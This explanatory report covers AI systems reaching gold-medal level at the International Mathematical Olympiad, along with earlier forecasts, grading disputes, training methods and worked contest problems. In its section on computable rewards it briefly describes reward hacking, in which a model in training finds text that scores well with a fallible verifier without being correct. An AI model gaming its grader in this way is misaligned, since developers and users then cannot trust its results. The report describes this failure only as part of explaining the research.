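# AI and gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad: the evidence, the forecasts and how they fared

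## The contest, the gold line and the systems that attempt it

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly mathematics contest for school students. AI systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI first scored at its gold-medal level in July 2025, and in July 2026 several developers reported perfect scores. The remaining question is which reasons for expecting a gold-level score early or late were sound.

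A forecaster can name the right year for a bad reason, and a system can reach a gold-medal score without the ability people thought that score would show. In 2025, Google's and OpenAI's models solved the same five of the six problems, just enough for gold. *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), an essay from the research group Epoch AI, called this weak evidence of new ability because the five problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than any they had solved. Judging a dispute like this requires some knowledge of how the contest works and exactly what each developer claimed.

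### Six problems in nine hours

A country can send up to six contestants, who must be under 20 and not yet at university. Each works alone. The 2026 contest, in Shanghai, drew 666 contestants from 117 teams, both records, according to the Mathematical Association of America's *Team USA Takes Second Place at 67th IMO* (2026).

The International Mathematical Olympiad's *Regulations* (2025) set the format. Contestants sit two papers on consecutive days, each with three problems and a limit of four and a half hours. They may use pens, rulers and compasses, but not books, calculators, computers or phones. The participating countries propose the problems, a committee in the host country draws up a shortlist, and a Jury of team leaders picks the six. Under the rules, the problems should be new and should not have been used in any other competition. This is important for testing AI systems trained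 on most of the mathematics on the internet, because they should not be able to recite a stored solution, though a similar problem may still be in their training data.

Each day normally has one easy, one medium and one hard problem, so P1 and P4 are usually the easiest of the six and P3 and P6 the hardest. Most high-school students could not solve even the easy ones. In 2024 most contestants solved P1 and P4, about a third got full marks on each of P2 and P5, and very few solved P3 or P6.

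Each of the six problems is worth up to 7 points, awarded in whole numbers, for a maximum of 42. Some problems ask contestants to prove a given statement and others ask them to find a number or a formula, but even then a correct answer without a proof earns at most 1 point, as Epoch AI (2025) explains in a preview of that year's contest. Graders also give partial credit sparingly.

A team's own leaders mark its scripts, and coordinators provided by the host mark them independently. Both use a marking scheme that the Jury approved before the contest. The two sides then meet to agree on a score. If they can't, the dispute goes to the captain for that problem, then to the chief coordinator and, as a last resort, to the Jury.

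### Where the gold line comes from

The Jury sets the score needed for a gold medal each year. The regulations cap medals at half the contestants, unless two thirds of the Jury votes to exceed the cap, and specify a ratio of roughly 1:2:3 for gold, silver and bronze. Gold therefore goes to about the top twelfth of contestants, or 8 per cent. *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices* (Myers, 2026) traces the history of the rule and describes how the Jury applies it. Since 2015, Jury members have debated the boundaries using charts that show medal counts but not the corresponding scores, to make it harder for leaders to vote for their own students. In 2026 the cap was 333 medals, and the Jury exceeded it by awarding 349.

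The lines for 2022 to 2025 below come from the International Mathematical Olympiad's *Results* page. The line for 2026 comes from the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026), and the number of golds that year comes from Myers.

| Year | Gold line (of 42) | Gold medals | Contestants | Share with gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 34 | 44 | 589 | 7.5% |
| 2023 | 32 | 54 | 618 | 8.7% |
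| 2024 | 29 | 58 | 609 | 9.5% |
| 2025 | 35 | 72 | 630 | 11.4% |
| 2026 | 29 | 55 | 666 | 8.3% |

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports that a system from the chip maker NVIDIA scored 30 in 2026. That was one point above the year's gold cutoff, but the same score would have earned silver in 2022, 2023 and 2025. In 2025 it would have fallen five points short of gold.

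Each problem is worth seven points, so a gold line of 35 requires the equivalent of five complete solutions, while a line of 29 requires the equivalent of four plus one point. One British contestant won gold in 2026 with 29 points, from full marks on four problems, nothing on P3 and one point on P6. Google DeepMind's pair of systems solved four problems in 2024 for 28 points, which was silver level that year but would have won gold in 2017 or 2021. The gold line has ranged from 24 in 2021 to 42 in 1987, when only a perfect paper earned gold.

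The gold line depends only on how the human contestants score. That is fair enough for them, because they all sit the same paper and the medal ranks them against each other, but it makes gold an odd measure of a machine. Epoch AI called medals "a fickle metric" because the line is set this way and because people and AI systems find problems hard for different reasons. A system could win gold on a paper that suits machines and troubles teenagers, while a much better system could miss it on a paper with the opposite character. A forecast of "AI gold by 2025" is therefore partly about the machines and partly about which six problems a committee chooses.

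### Six terms

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next fragment of text. Training on an enormous quantity of writing adjusts the model's millions or billions of internal numbers until its predictions become good. Chatbots run on such models. Given a mathematics problem, a language model can write out a line of reasoning and then a solution, the same way it writes anything else.

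In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts, each attempt gets a score (the reward), and the training procedure makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. NVIDIA's team, for instance, trained one version of its model in batches of 128 problems with 16 attempts at each. They kept only problems that the starting model had solved in one, two or three of four tries. Such a filter helps because when all attempts at a problem succeed, or all fail, the model has nothing to learn from comparing them.

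A final-answer problem has a number or an expression as its solution. For example, the remainder when 7 to the power of 100 is divided by 13 is 9, and a few lines of code can check whether a model gave that answer. This makes the reward for training easy to compute and hard to dispute. Epoch AI observed before the 2025 contest that the reinforcement learning that made language models good at mathematics relied heavily on problems of this sort. However, a lucky guess earns the same reward as a sound argument, whereas the IMO grades the reasoning.

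A natural-language proof is written in ordinary mathematical prose, as contestants' proofs are. No program can check it line by line with certainty, so a person or another model has to read it. A model in that role is called a verifier. Verifiers make mistakes, and different verifiers can err in the same direction. NVIDIA's own verifier and a separate panel of models both scored the company's 2026 submission at roughly 32 points, because both credited work on P3 and P6 that the official graders gave one point per problem.

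A formal proof is written in a computer language, the best known of which is Lean, and software checks every step. If the check passes, the proof is correct and no judge has to assess it. AlphaProof, the Google DeepMind system behind most of the 2024 result, writes only Lean. A companion program, AlphaGeometry 2, handled geometry in its own specialised language. The drawback of formal proof is that a person or program must first state the problem correctly in the formal language.

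Test-time compute is the computation a system uses while solving a problem, rather than during training. The simplest way to use more of it is to make more attempts. NVIDIA's system began each 2026 problem with 384 attempted proofs and generated 16 separate judgments of each. If no proof passed all 16, it chose the most promising ones and wrote 192 revisions based on the criticisms, for up to eight rounds. The full competition run used about 4,800 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for an hour), while a human contestant has nine hours to solve the problems.

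### Conditions on a claim of gold

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, and a former IMO gold medallist, pointed out that what AI can do depends on how one tests it, as Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* reports. Two developers can both claim gold and mean rather different achievements. The differences mostly come down to five conditions:

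- whether the system kept to the human time limit
- whether the IMO's own graders marked the solutions
- whether a person translated the problems into a formal language, or otherwise helped
- whether the developer released the model openly before the contest
- whether the system could use the internet or outside tools.

Google's silver-level result in 2024 took two to three days of computation, according to SpaceDaily (2025). A year later Google's system worked within the official limit of 4.5 hours, as The Express Tribune reported from the company's own account. Epoch AI gave the extra days of 2024 little weight, reasoning that engineers can usually speed a system up once it can solve the problem at all. That is reasonable for judging ability, but it doesn't help a forecaster whose bet included the time limit. The limit is less restrictive for a machine, which can run hundreds of attempts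 in parallel, but it can still affect the score. NVIDIA's team let its search on P6 continue after the deadline, and at 8 hours 25 minutes the system produced a new proof. Independent mathematicians unofficially gave this proof 4 points out of 7, compared with the 1 point earned by the proof submitted in time.

Grading is more contentious. In 2025 the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed Google DeepMind's score in a statement published by the company and reprinted by Dawn (2025). Demis Hassabis, who heads the company, said in a post preserved on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog that IMO coordinators had officially graded and certified the work. OpenAI instead had three former IMO medallists mark each proof. It is doubtful that outside experts can reproduce an IMO mark in borderline cases. Myers and Buzzard (2025) had discussed the matter weeks earlier on a forum for users of Lean.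 Myers argued there that a fair comparison with human scores needs the same marking schemes, which are not public, and that developers should therefore have asked the organisers for coordinators' time well in advance.

AI results called "official" in 2025 may not all have been marked in the usual IMO way. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes company representatives walking around the closing party with laptops and asking coordinators to evaluate scripts on the spot. The coordinator objected that this skipped the confidential marking scheme, the leaders' input and the discussion among coordinators, which keep IMO marks consistent, and that no formal agreement governed AI participation. This is one person's account, and it does not show that any mark was wrong. The procedure looks firmer in 2026. According to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at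 top maths contest* (2026), companies received the problems after the human contestants had finished, had to submit within a set time, and sent their solutions to the organisers for marking. But not every perfect score reported that summer went through this process. The Romanian daily Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) lists two that did, by the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu, and four from an investor's private test, in which agents built on the language model Claude did the marking.

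A good mark from an IMO grader shows that the text is a proof, but not where it came from. Dolinar said the IMO "cannot validate the methods", including the amount of computation, any human involvement, or whether anyone could reproduce the result.

Translating the problems is an innocent form of human help. A system that works only in Lean needs the problems stated in Lean, and people can do that for it. The translation is real mathematical work, above all in geometry, where Lean's library still lacked some of the necessary definitions in mid-2025. Willison thought the 2025 result much more impressive than its predecessor partly because nobody had to translate anything. Hints in the prompt, the instructions that a user gives the model along with the problem, are less innocent. One commenter on the coordinator's post recalled that people who solved 2025 problems with the publicly available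 Gemini 2.5 Pro had added lines suggesting induction for P1 and analytic geometry for P2. Such hints matter because, for a strong contestant, finding the method that works can be half the work of solving a problem.

Open release before the contest is the strictest of the five conditions, and perhaps the most consequential for a long-range forecast. Nobody can tune a published model on problems that do not exist yet, and anyone with enough hardware can rerun it. OpenAI's 2025 model offered neither safeguard. It was experimental, and the company planned to release nothing with that level of mathematical ability for several months, so outsiders could read the proofs but could not repeat the test. NVIDIA's 2026 system partly met the condition. One of its three models was the company's unmodified general release, and the company published the other two, with their training data and code, alongside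 its report on the contest.

Internet access matters most when a system is tested after the contest, because it can then search for the solutions. Calculators, programming environments and formal provers help in subtler ways, and the rules for humans forbid all of them. NVIDIA's system had none of these tools and no internet connection. The ban on books is harder to apply to a language model, because it retains knowledge from the text it was trained on. Epoch AI gives the example of P3 from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a national contest in the same format. The problem was related to a specialised topic called Gabriel graphs, a connection the organisers presumably did not expect students to spot. The models spotted it but still could not solve the problem.

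## The case for an early date: score trends, checkable rewards and a reachable target

No AI system had reached gold level in 2021 or 2022, so forecasters had to argue from other evidence. Those who expected gold soon could point to rising scores on easier contests, a training method that needs only an easy way to mark answers, the fact that a gold medal doesn't require solving the hardest problems, or how little effort anyone had yet made. These arguments are largely independent of one another.

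### Rising scores on easier contests

For *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) collected 12,500 problems from American school contests. The hardest come from exams such as the AIME, an invitational contest for strong students. Every answer has one standard form and appears in a marked box, so a program can grade it by comparing text. The language models of the time got between 3.0 and 6.9 per cent right. The team also gave six university students 20 problems each and an hour to solve them, doing the calculations by hand. One who disliked mathematics got 8 right. A three-time IMO gold medallist got 18 right and missed the other two because of arithmetic errors.

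At that point the trend favoured a late date. The smallest model in one family, with 0.1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), scored 5.4 per cent, and the largest, with 1.5 billion, scored 6.9. At that rate a tenfold increase in size adds about 1.3 percentage points, so reaching 40 per cent would take another 26 tenfold increases. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that this would require about 10^35 parameters, called it impractical, and concluded that the field needed new algorithms. They also found that models did worse when they wrote out their working before answering, although nearly all later progress came from models that do this.

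Fifteen months later the extrapolation had failed. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) created Minerva by further training PaLM, a general language model from Google, on mathematical web pages and scientific papers. PaLM scored 8.8 per cent on MATH and Minerva scored 33.6 per cent. When Minerva wrote 64 solutions to each problem and the researchers took the most common final answer, its score rose to 50.3 per cent. Minerva had 540 billion parameters, about 23 orders of magnitude fewer than the extrapolation implied were needed for a lower score.

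By January 2025 the best models were close to the maximum score on MATH. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives a score of 97.3 per cent on a 500-problem sample of it. Attention had moved to the AIME, whose answers are whole numbers, but models soon neared the maximum there too. After the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, Epoch AI's *math competitions* recorded several models above 95 per cent at each of the easier difficulty ratings. GPT-5 averaged 69 per cent on the four hardest AIME problems in Epoch's sample, but it solved each of them at least once in four tries, so Epoch attributed the failures to unreliability rather than inability.

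In early 2022, forecasters could infer very little from these scores. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), wrote of AI theorem proving that "we have ~no trend to extrapolate". He was right about theorem proving, and scores on MATH, the nearest substitute, were still misleading. After Minerva, forecasters could base a prediction of an early date on a real trend.

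Even then, the trend was in final answers. Lewkowycz and colleagues counted a solution as correct if its final answer matched the reference, regardless of the reasoning, and they left proof questions out of the undergraduate test set they built. Their voting method also relied on final answers. It works because correct solutions agree on one answer while wrong ones scatter over many. Two correct proofs of the same theorem may have hardly a sentence in common, so nobody can simply count votes among proofs. A forecaster who used the MATH curve to predict olympiad results was assuming that getting better at finding answers would also make models better at writing proofs.

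### Rewards that a program can compute

The usual precedent was the board game Go. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program from 2017, learned by playing against itself, without studying human games. The rules of Go determine who won, so every game produces a correct reward with almost no computation. The opponent is a version of the same program, so it stays at about the right strength as the program improves. In 2020 David McAllester proposed something similar for mathematics, theorem provers that would get better through open-ended self-improvement. As Hendrycks and colleagues recount, Christian Szegedy argued the same year that work on formal provers alone would not be enough, because translating advanced mathematics into a formal language by hand takes far too long.

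DeepSeek's experiment is the clearest public demonstration that training with checkable rewards works for final answers. The company started from a language model that had finished its general training and skipped the usual next stage, in which a model imitates worked solutions. At each step, the model, called DeepSeek-R1-Zero, made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, and a program checked the answers. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to laying out the reasoning in the required format.

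What an attempt contributes to training depends on how the other attempts at the same question did:

advantage = (reward of this attempt − average reward of the 16) ÷ standard deviation of the 16 rewards

If four out of 16 attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25, counting only the reward for correctness. Each right attempt then gets an advantage of about 1.7, and each wrong one gets about −0.6. If only one attempt is right, its advantage is nearly 4, so a rare success has a large effect on the model.

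The model made about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 training steps, far more than any panel of mathematicians could mark. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, and to 86.7 per cent with voting. Its solutions also grew longer, and it rechecked its work and tried other approaches more often, although it was not directly rewarded for either habit. *DeepSeek-R1* presents this as evidence that human examples can hold a model back.

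The phrase "without human examples" needs some qualification, however. The starting model had already been trained on an enormous amount of human writing, including mathematics. The method also needs questions with known answers. The model began at 15.6 per cent, so training could reinforce some correct answers from the start. Sceptics emphasised what happens when a model produces no correct answers.

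The analogy with Go is weaker for olympiad proofs, mostly because a fallible verifier has to replace the rules of the game. A model in training tends to find text that scores well with the verifier without being correct, a failure known as reward hacking. DeepSeek's team had seen this happen in large training runs, so they chose not to use learned verifiers on reasoning tasks. Formal languages such as Lean restore an exact check, but they introduce the translation problem that Szegedy raised.

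Mathematics also has no opponent to generate training material. Self-play in Go supplies an endless stream of games at the right level, but someone has to find or invent mathematical problems. Moshkov and colleagues report that NVIDIA filtered a large public collection for problems of suitable difficulty and kept 9,597. These were enough to improve the model, but the supply is finite, and more of the problems would be too easy for a better model.

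### Four problems out of six

One argument for an early date is that a contestant can usually skip a problem or two and still win gold. This argument doesn't depend on a theory of how machines learn.

A commenter under Christiano's post worked this out in points. He had won an IMO silver medal in 2016 and recently sat on the jury of the Romanian Master of Mathematics, a contest reputed to be harder than the IMO. Olympiad problems fall into algebra, combinatorics (roughly, counting and arranging), geometry and number theory. He considered a paper whose first day had combinatorics, number theory and geometry, and whose second day had geometry, algebra and combinatorics.

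| What the system needs | Problems in his example | Points | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A geometry solver | P3 and P4 | 14 | 14 |
| One easy combinatorics problem | P1 | 7 | 21 |
| One medium problem in number theory or algebra | P2 or P5 | 7 | 28 |

This route to gold does not require solving P6, the hard combinatorics problem. It starts with geometry, because coordinates turn a geometry problem into a system of polynomial equations that existing software can solve. Contestants call this bashing. According to the juror, the IMO Jury does not mind if a problem can be bashed, as long as the calculation would take a good contestant more than a few hours, but a program can do a few hours of human algebra very quickly. He thought specialised solvers could handle some number theory and algebra problems in the same way. His strongest example was the 2015 paper, on which a dedicated system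 might have scored 35 points while being nowhere near able to solve P6.

Another commenter gave the example of P3 from 2005, an inequality in three variables. Any program with a routine for writing expressions as sums of squares can prove it in one line.

The juror considered it extremely likely that a solver for most IMO geometry was already possible in 2022, with translating the text as the main difficulty. It took about two years for anyone to show this. According to TechRepublic's *Did OpenAI Win Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad?*, Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry could solve 54 per cent of the contest's geometry problems since 2000 when it was released in January 2024, and a second version reached 84 per cent by February 2025. A later comment under Christiano's post reports that in April 2024 other researchers combined AlphaGeometry with an older algebraic method and solved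 27 problems on a 30-problem test, compared with 25.9 for human gold medallists.

That is close to what the juror needed, though the estimate leaves little room for error. If a paper has two geometry problems and the results on them are independent, a solver that succeeds on 84 per cent of such problems gets both about 71 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for one that succeeds on 54 per cent. The paper must also contain two geometry problems, and the other two pieces must work.

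The larger problem is that 28 points would not have won gold in any of the four contests in the forecast window. It was six points short in 2022, four in 2023, one in 2024 and seven in 2025. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) records 28 as the silver line for 2025. In early 2022, a total of 28 looked comfortable because the gold line had just fallen to 24. The juror did allow for years in which contestants find the medium problems easy and a system must solve both. Solving both would bring the total to 35, enough for gold in all four years, but that is harder to forecast.

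Christiano doubted that gold would come by 2025, yet he accepted much of the case for an early date. His intuition was that the hardest problems, especially the ad hoc ones, were very hard for machines. But he thought that solving those problems was less closely correlated with winning gold for machines than for people, and he wrote that his probability of gold "had to go way up" as a result. The window also covered four contests, and with what he called "4 swings" it was fairly likely that one of the papers would suit a machine. If the chance of gold is 5 per cent each year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one gold in four years is about 19 per cent.

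This argument holds only if there are enough serious attempts. Moshkov and colleagues date the first competitive AI results at the contest to 2024. Two serious attempts, each with a 5 per cent chance of success, give only about a 10 per cent chance that at least one succeeds, and the chance could be lower because the same weakness in a system can make both fail.

### Prizes and rivalry

Christiano attributed the missing trend to low investment in theorem proving, because the work had little economic importance. He usually expected technology to advance smoothly in crowded fields, but did not think this applied to theorem proving. A neglected problem can be solved quickly once somebody funds a serious attempt. If gold did arrive by 2025, he said, he would give more weight to engineering effort, and less to gradual increases in model size, as what drives the pace of AI progress. Forecasters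 can't tell from low past spending whether or when investment will rise.

Some people were already working towards an AI that could win gold. The IMO Grand Challenge, which grew out of the Lean community, asked for a system that takes formally stated problems and returns formal proofs, with its code made public before the first day of the contest. In *$10mn AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize Launches* (November 2023), the trading firm XTX Markets promised $5 million to the first publicly shared model to perform at gold level in a competition approved by the prize's organisers, and up to $5 million more for progress along the way. Under the prize's design principles, models read the problems in the same form as contestants do and write solutions that an expert panel can grade. In *AI Math Olympiad Prize*, a discussion among Lean users, Renshaw (2023) identified this move from formal to ordinary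 mathematics as the big difference from the Grand Challenge, though he still expected formal methods to be the best way to succeed.

The progress prizes started at an easier level, with sets of 50 questions that a computer could mark. For the first, in 2024, the AIMO Prize set aside about $1.05 million, most of it for a score of at least 47 out of 50, which nobody won. Numina placed first among 1,161 teams and received $131,072, according to ANP Persportaal's *First AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize Won By Team Numina*. By December 2025, during the third round, open models had reached 38 out of 50, as Deleted User 968128 (2025) noted in *Kaggle, 38/50 already via open models, $2M prize fund*, and about $1.6 million was on offer for a score of 47.

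The $5 million grand prize appears to have been still unclaimed in July 2026. NII's *Fields Model Day with AIMO Winners and Organisers* (2026), a notice published that month by Japan's National Institute of Informatics, lists over $2.5 million in awards for the year and more than 4,000 teams, but mentions no grand prize. A month earlier, the AIMO Prize (2026) had announced a contest much closer to the IMO, with six IMO-style problems and expert grading of proofs, open only to three families of fully open models. A gold-level score at the olympiad itself wins the $5 million only if the organisers have approved that route.

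The prize therefore motivated the wrong people for an early gold, since OpenAI and Google kept their 2025 models private and could not have claimed it. Competition for attention seems to explain their behaviour better. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) recounts that OpenAI announced its score straight after the closing ceremony, before the party, while Google DeepMind waited until the following Monday. A year later, the first developers to announce were Huawei and the social-media company Xiaohongshu. Xiaohongshu was entering for the first time, and it pointed out that no language model had previously earned a perfect score under the IMO's official judging, according to NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly*.

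### Which argument describes what happened

The argument from checkable rewards comes closest to what happened, though not in its original form. In a statement that Willison preserved, Alexander Wei of OpenAI credited the 2025 result to "general-purpose reinforcement learning and test-time compute scaling", which he contrasted with narrow methods built for one task. The Express Tribune reported that Google, which had used specialised mathematical systems to reach silver in 2024, changed to a general-purpose model for gold. The strict analogy with Go, in which software checks each attempt exactly, better fits AlphaProof, one of the systems behind the 2024 silver, because it learned from proofs that Lean had checked.

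NVIDIA's 2026 system, the gold-level entry with the fullest public record, was trained with a language model marking its proofs. DeepSeek had refused to trust this kind of judge in January 2025, but later that year it published DeepSeekMath-V2, from which NVIDIA took most of its reward design. The weakness in the argument was therefore real, but developers overcame it well enough for a medal.

The juror's arithmetic also fits 2024 best, when Google DeepMind's pairing of a geometry program with a prover scored his 28 points, one short of gold. The 2025 golds required solving a fifth problem, but his broader point, that a medal can be within reach while the hardest problems are not, agrees with Epoch AI's reading of that year's problems. NVIDIA's 2026 gold looks even more like his plan, with full marks on every problem except P3 and P6. However, NVIDIA used one general approach for all six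 problems and no geometry solver.

Anyone who relied on the score trend after 2022 would have predicted the right date, since language models mastered the AIME and reached the gold line in the same year. But the trend did not explain why models that could find correct answers would also learn to write proofs. The decisive spending went into general language models, so the low investment in theorem proving that Christiano cited was a poor guide to how soon a gold would come. None of the arguments gave much weight to the other half of Wei's explanation, computation used while solving the problem, although an early version had appeared in 2022, when taking a vote among 64 attempts raised Minerva's score by 17 points without further training.

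## The case that olympiad problems differ in kind from school mathematics

A forecaster could accept that language models were getting better at school contests and still expect gold to be a long way off, on the grounds that the olympiad calls for a different ability. Various people made parts of this argument. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. A school problem asks a student to apply a procedure that a teacher has already taught.
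2. An olympiad problem asks a contestant to find an idea that no lesson supplied, and then to prove that it works.
3. Progress at applying procedures is therefore no evidence of progress at finding ideas or writing proofs.
4. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already sometimes does. If a model never writes a correct olympiad proof, there is no success to reward.

If all this is right, neither the rising scores nor the training method behind them was a reason to expect gold soon.

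The description of school problems fits homework better than it fits the tests on which models had improved. MATH and the AIME consist of contest problems, many of which need a trick. The clear difference from the olympiad is that they require only a final answer.

The claim about reinforcement learning depends heavily on the word "never". A model that succeeds on average once in a thousand attempts can look incapable after ten. But over a thousand independent attempts, it has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, and training can then reinforce that success.

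A solver can also fail because it lacks one small idea. P2 of 2024 was to find the pairs of positive integers a and b for which the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a eventually stops changing as n grows. The trick is to look at remainders after division by ab + 1. Lemmata's *AlphaProof and the IMO*, a blog post from before the 2025 contest, reports that neither OpenAI's o4-mini-high nor Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the problem in about a dozen tries. After a one-line hint to use ab + 1, Gemini still failed, but o4-mini-high wrote a valid proof.

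### A school problem, an easy olympiad problem and a hard one

Suppose a school exercise is to find the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100. A student who has learned that the first n whole numbers add up to n(n + 1)/2 can substitute 100 for n and get 5,050, without having to discover anything or write a proof.

P1 of the 2024 olympiad uses the same formula. Chen (2024), in *IMO 2024 Solution Notes*, sets out the problem and a solution. Write ⌊x⌋ for x rounded down to a whole number. The task is to find every real number α for which

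⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋

is divisible by n, whatever positive whole number n is.

The answer is the even integers. If α is an even integer, the rounding changes nothing and the sum is α × n(n + 1)/2, which is a multiple of n because α/2 is a whole number. Odd integers fail at n = 2, where the sum is 3α, which is odd.

For the other values of α, the contestant can use the fact that adding 2 to α adds n(n + 1) to the sum. This is a multiple of n, so it doesn't affect divisibility by n, and only values between −1 and 1 need to be considered. If α is positive, take the first whole number m for which mα reaches 1. Every earlier term rounds down to 0 and this one rounds down to 1, so the sum is 1, which m does not divide. A similar argument deals with negative values. The shift by 2 is a modest idea, but the contestant has to think of it, and the argument has to cover infinitely many numbers at once.

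P3 from the same year is much further from school mathematics. It concerns a sequence that begins with any finite list of positive integers, after which each new term is the number of times the previous term has appeared so far. Starting from a single 1, the sequence runs 1, 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, ..., with a 1 in every second place. Contestants had to prove that for every starting list, either the terms in odd places or the terms in even places eventually repeat in a cycle. Only eight of the 609 contestants got full marks.

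There is no equation to manipulate here, and no standard first step. The solution in Chen's notes starts by inventing a picture. Each number has its own tower, which gains a block whenever that number appears, and the height the tower then reaches is the next number in the sequence. With this picture in hand, the proof goes through several stages:

- The sequence eventually alternates between small numbers from a fixed finite set and large numbers.
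- Each small number then depends only on the previous small number and on the differences in height between a few towers.
- Those differences stay within fixed bounds, so only finitely many situations are possible. One of them must eventually recur, and from there the small numbers repeat.

In its preview of the 2025 contest, Epoch AI wrote that the harder problems require abstraction, creativity and depth as well as careful work and a good contest education. Abstraction means deriving general truths about the subject instead of putting numbers into formulas, creativity means coming up with something new, and depth is the number of steps in the solution. P1 requires little of any of these, while P3 requires a lot of all three. In P3, the towers are the creative step, the alternation is a general truth about every such sequence, and the full proof runs to several pages.

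The division helps because depth is a matter of degree. A tired teenager with 90 minutes per problem finds twenty linked steps very hard, but a machine that makes few errors may not. If olympiad problems differ in kind, the difference has to lie in creativity and perhaps abstraction.

### The dispute under a $500 bet

In May 2023 azsantosk (2023), a user of the forum LessWrong, announced a bet in *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*. Commenters soon discussed whether an AI trained on old contest problems should count, and then what kind of mathematics the olympiad involves.

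One commenter held that the problems a contestant must solve to win gold are "much closer to research math than high school math", so solving new ones after studying old ones would be impressive in itself. A former member of the South Korean team partly disagreed, arguing that olympiad problems can only be so hard because they must be solvable within a time limit and the intended solution fits on a page, while research problems have no such limit. Contestants also know that every problem has a solution and that any statement they are asked to prove is true, whereas a researcher may spend a year trying to prove something false.

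Another commenter thought the last point mattered little for machines, because a program can try to prove and disprove a statement in parallel for about twice the effort. The commenter estimated that an olympiad problem takes people 100 to 1,000 times as long as the questions machines could then answer automatically, and that the hardest research problems take 100 to 1,000 times as long again.

Another commenter put rough numbers on the same idea, rating school problems at 1, olympiad problems at 100 and typical research problems at 10,000. The commenter rated GPT-3 at 1 and GPT-4 at 10, which implied that GPT-5 would reach olympiad level. The commenter was uncomfortable with that conclusion and looked for reasons to doubt it, such as the shortage of written material at the higher levels. GPT-5 came out a month after OpenAI's experimental model reached gold. The forecast extrapolated from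 two guesses, so its accuracy may have been luck. But if time is the right measure, school, olympiad and research problems all lie on one scale, with olympiad problems further along it than school problems.

The commenters also disagreed about whether olympiad ideas are untaught. Serious contestants work through old problems for years, and one commenter had met a gold medallist who had read tens of olympiad-level books on geometry alone. Another guessed that someone who had read every published olympiad problem would find a couple on each new paper familiar enough to solve without much creativity. Someone replied that a solver who spots the similarity still has a lot of reasoning to do. Both points seem right, and both favour language models, which have trained on far more old problems than any student has read and can reason at length.

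The remaining problems are ad hoc ones that resemble nothing before them, and Christiano expected these to be very hard for machines. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, his public disagreement with the AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, he needed a rule for identifying the hardest problem on each paper in advance. He chose P6, but would use P3 if P6 was geometry, or if P3 was combinatorics and P6 was algebra. He thought the problems that might be easy for software included many functional equations, in which the unknown is a function instead of a number. Two years later, P6 was a functional equation.

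### How AlphaProof solved P6 in 2024

The problem concerns functions f that take a rational number and return a rational number. For every choice of x and y, at least one of these equations must hold:

f(x + f(y)) = f(x) + y  or  f(f(x) + y) = x + f(y)

Contestants had to find the largest number of different values that f(r) + f(−r) can take as r varies. The answer is two, and only five contestants earned full marks.

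People solve it by collecting facts about f. Setting x and y to 0 gives f(f(0)) = f(0). With some work, they can show that f never takes the same value twice, so f(0) = 0. Further substitutions show that f takes every rational value, so it has an inverse, f⁻¹. They also show that f(−x) = −f⁻¹(x), so the question becomes how many values f(x) − f⁻¹(x) can take. Lemmata judges the rest harder still, because no standard technique applies.

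AlphaProof instead applied the given condition repeatedly to particular expressions, split the argument according to which equation held, and worked through all the resulting cases. Lean verified the proof. Epoch AI called it a long, tedious case-by-case analysis that no one would want to read, and noted that none of the seven solutions to P6 in the official grading guide looks like AlphaProof's. Lemmata gives the same assessment of the proof, but the two discussions share so much reasoning that they should count as one opinion.

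Lemmata also offers an explanation. As far as anyone outside the company knew, AlphaProof's training rewarded only finding a proof that Lean accepts. If long case-work is easier to find than insight, such training does not steer a system toward insight.

Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who helped to score the solutions, was more impressed. In the announcement by Google DeepMind (2024), he said that finding "a non-obvious construction like this" was well beyond what he had thought possible. This may not conflict with Epoch's reading, because a full solution to P6 has to prove that no function gives more than two values and also produce a function that gives two. The proof can be done by case-work, but finding the function may take some ingenuity.

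If Epoch's reading is right, it weakens the sceptics' argument as a forecast. The sceptics had assumed that hard olympiad problems require an idea. A person with pen, paper and a few hours needs one to solve P6, but a machine may be able to solve it by checking a huge number of cases without error. Epoch was right to think less of AlphaProof's mathematical ability for this, but the marking scheme awards seven points for any correct proof, even an inelegant one.

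### Why combinatorics was the expected barrier

AlphaProof failed on P3 and P5 that year, both combinatorics problems. About a third of the contestants solved P5, while fewer than one in a hundred solved P6, which AlphaProof did solve.

In P5 a snail named Turbo has to cross a grid of 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns from top to bottom. Every row except the first and last hides one monster, and no column holds more than one. When Turbo meets a monster he goes back to the top, but he remembers what he has seen. Contestants had to find the smallest number of attempts that guarantees he gets across.

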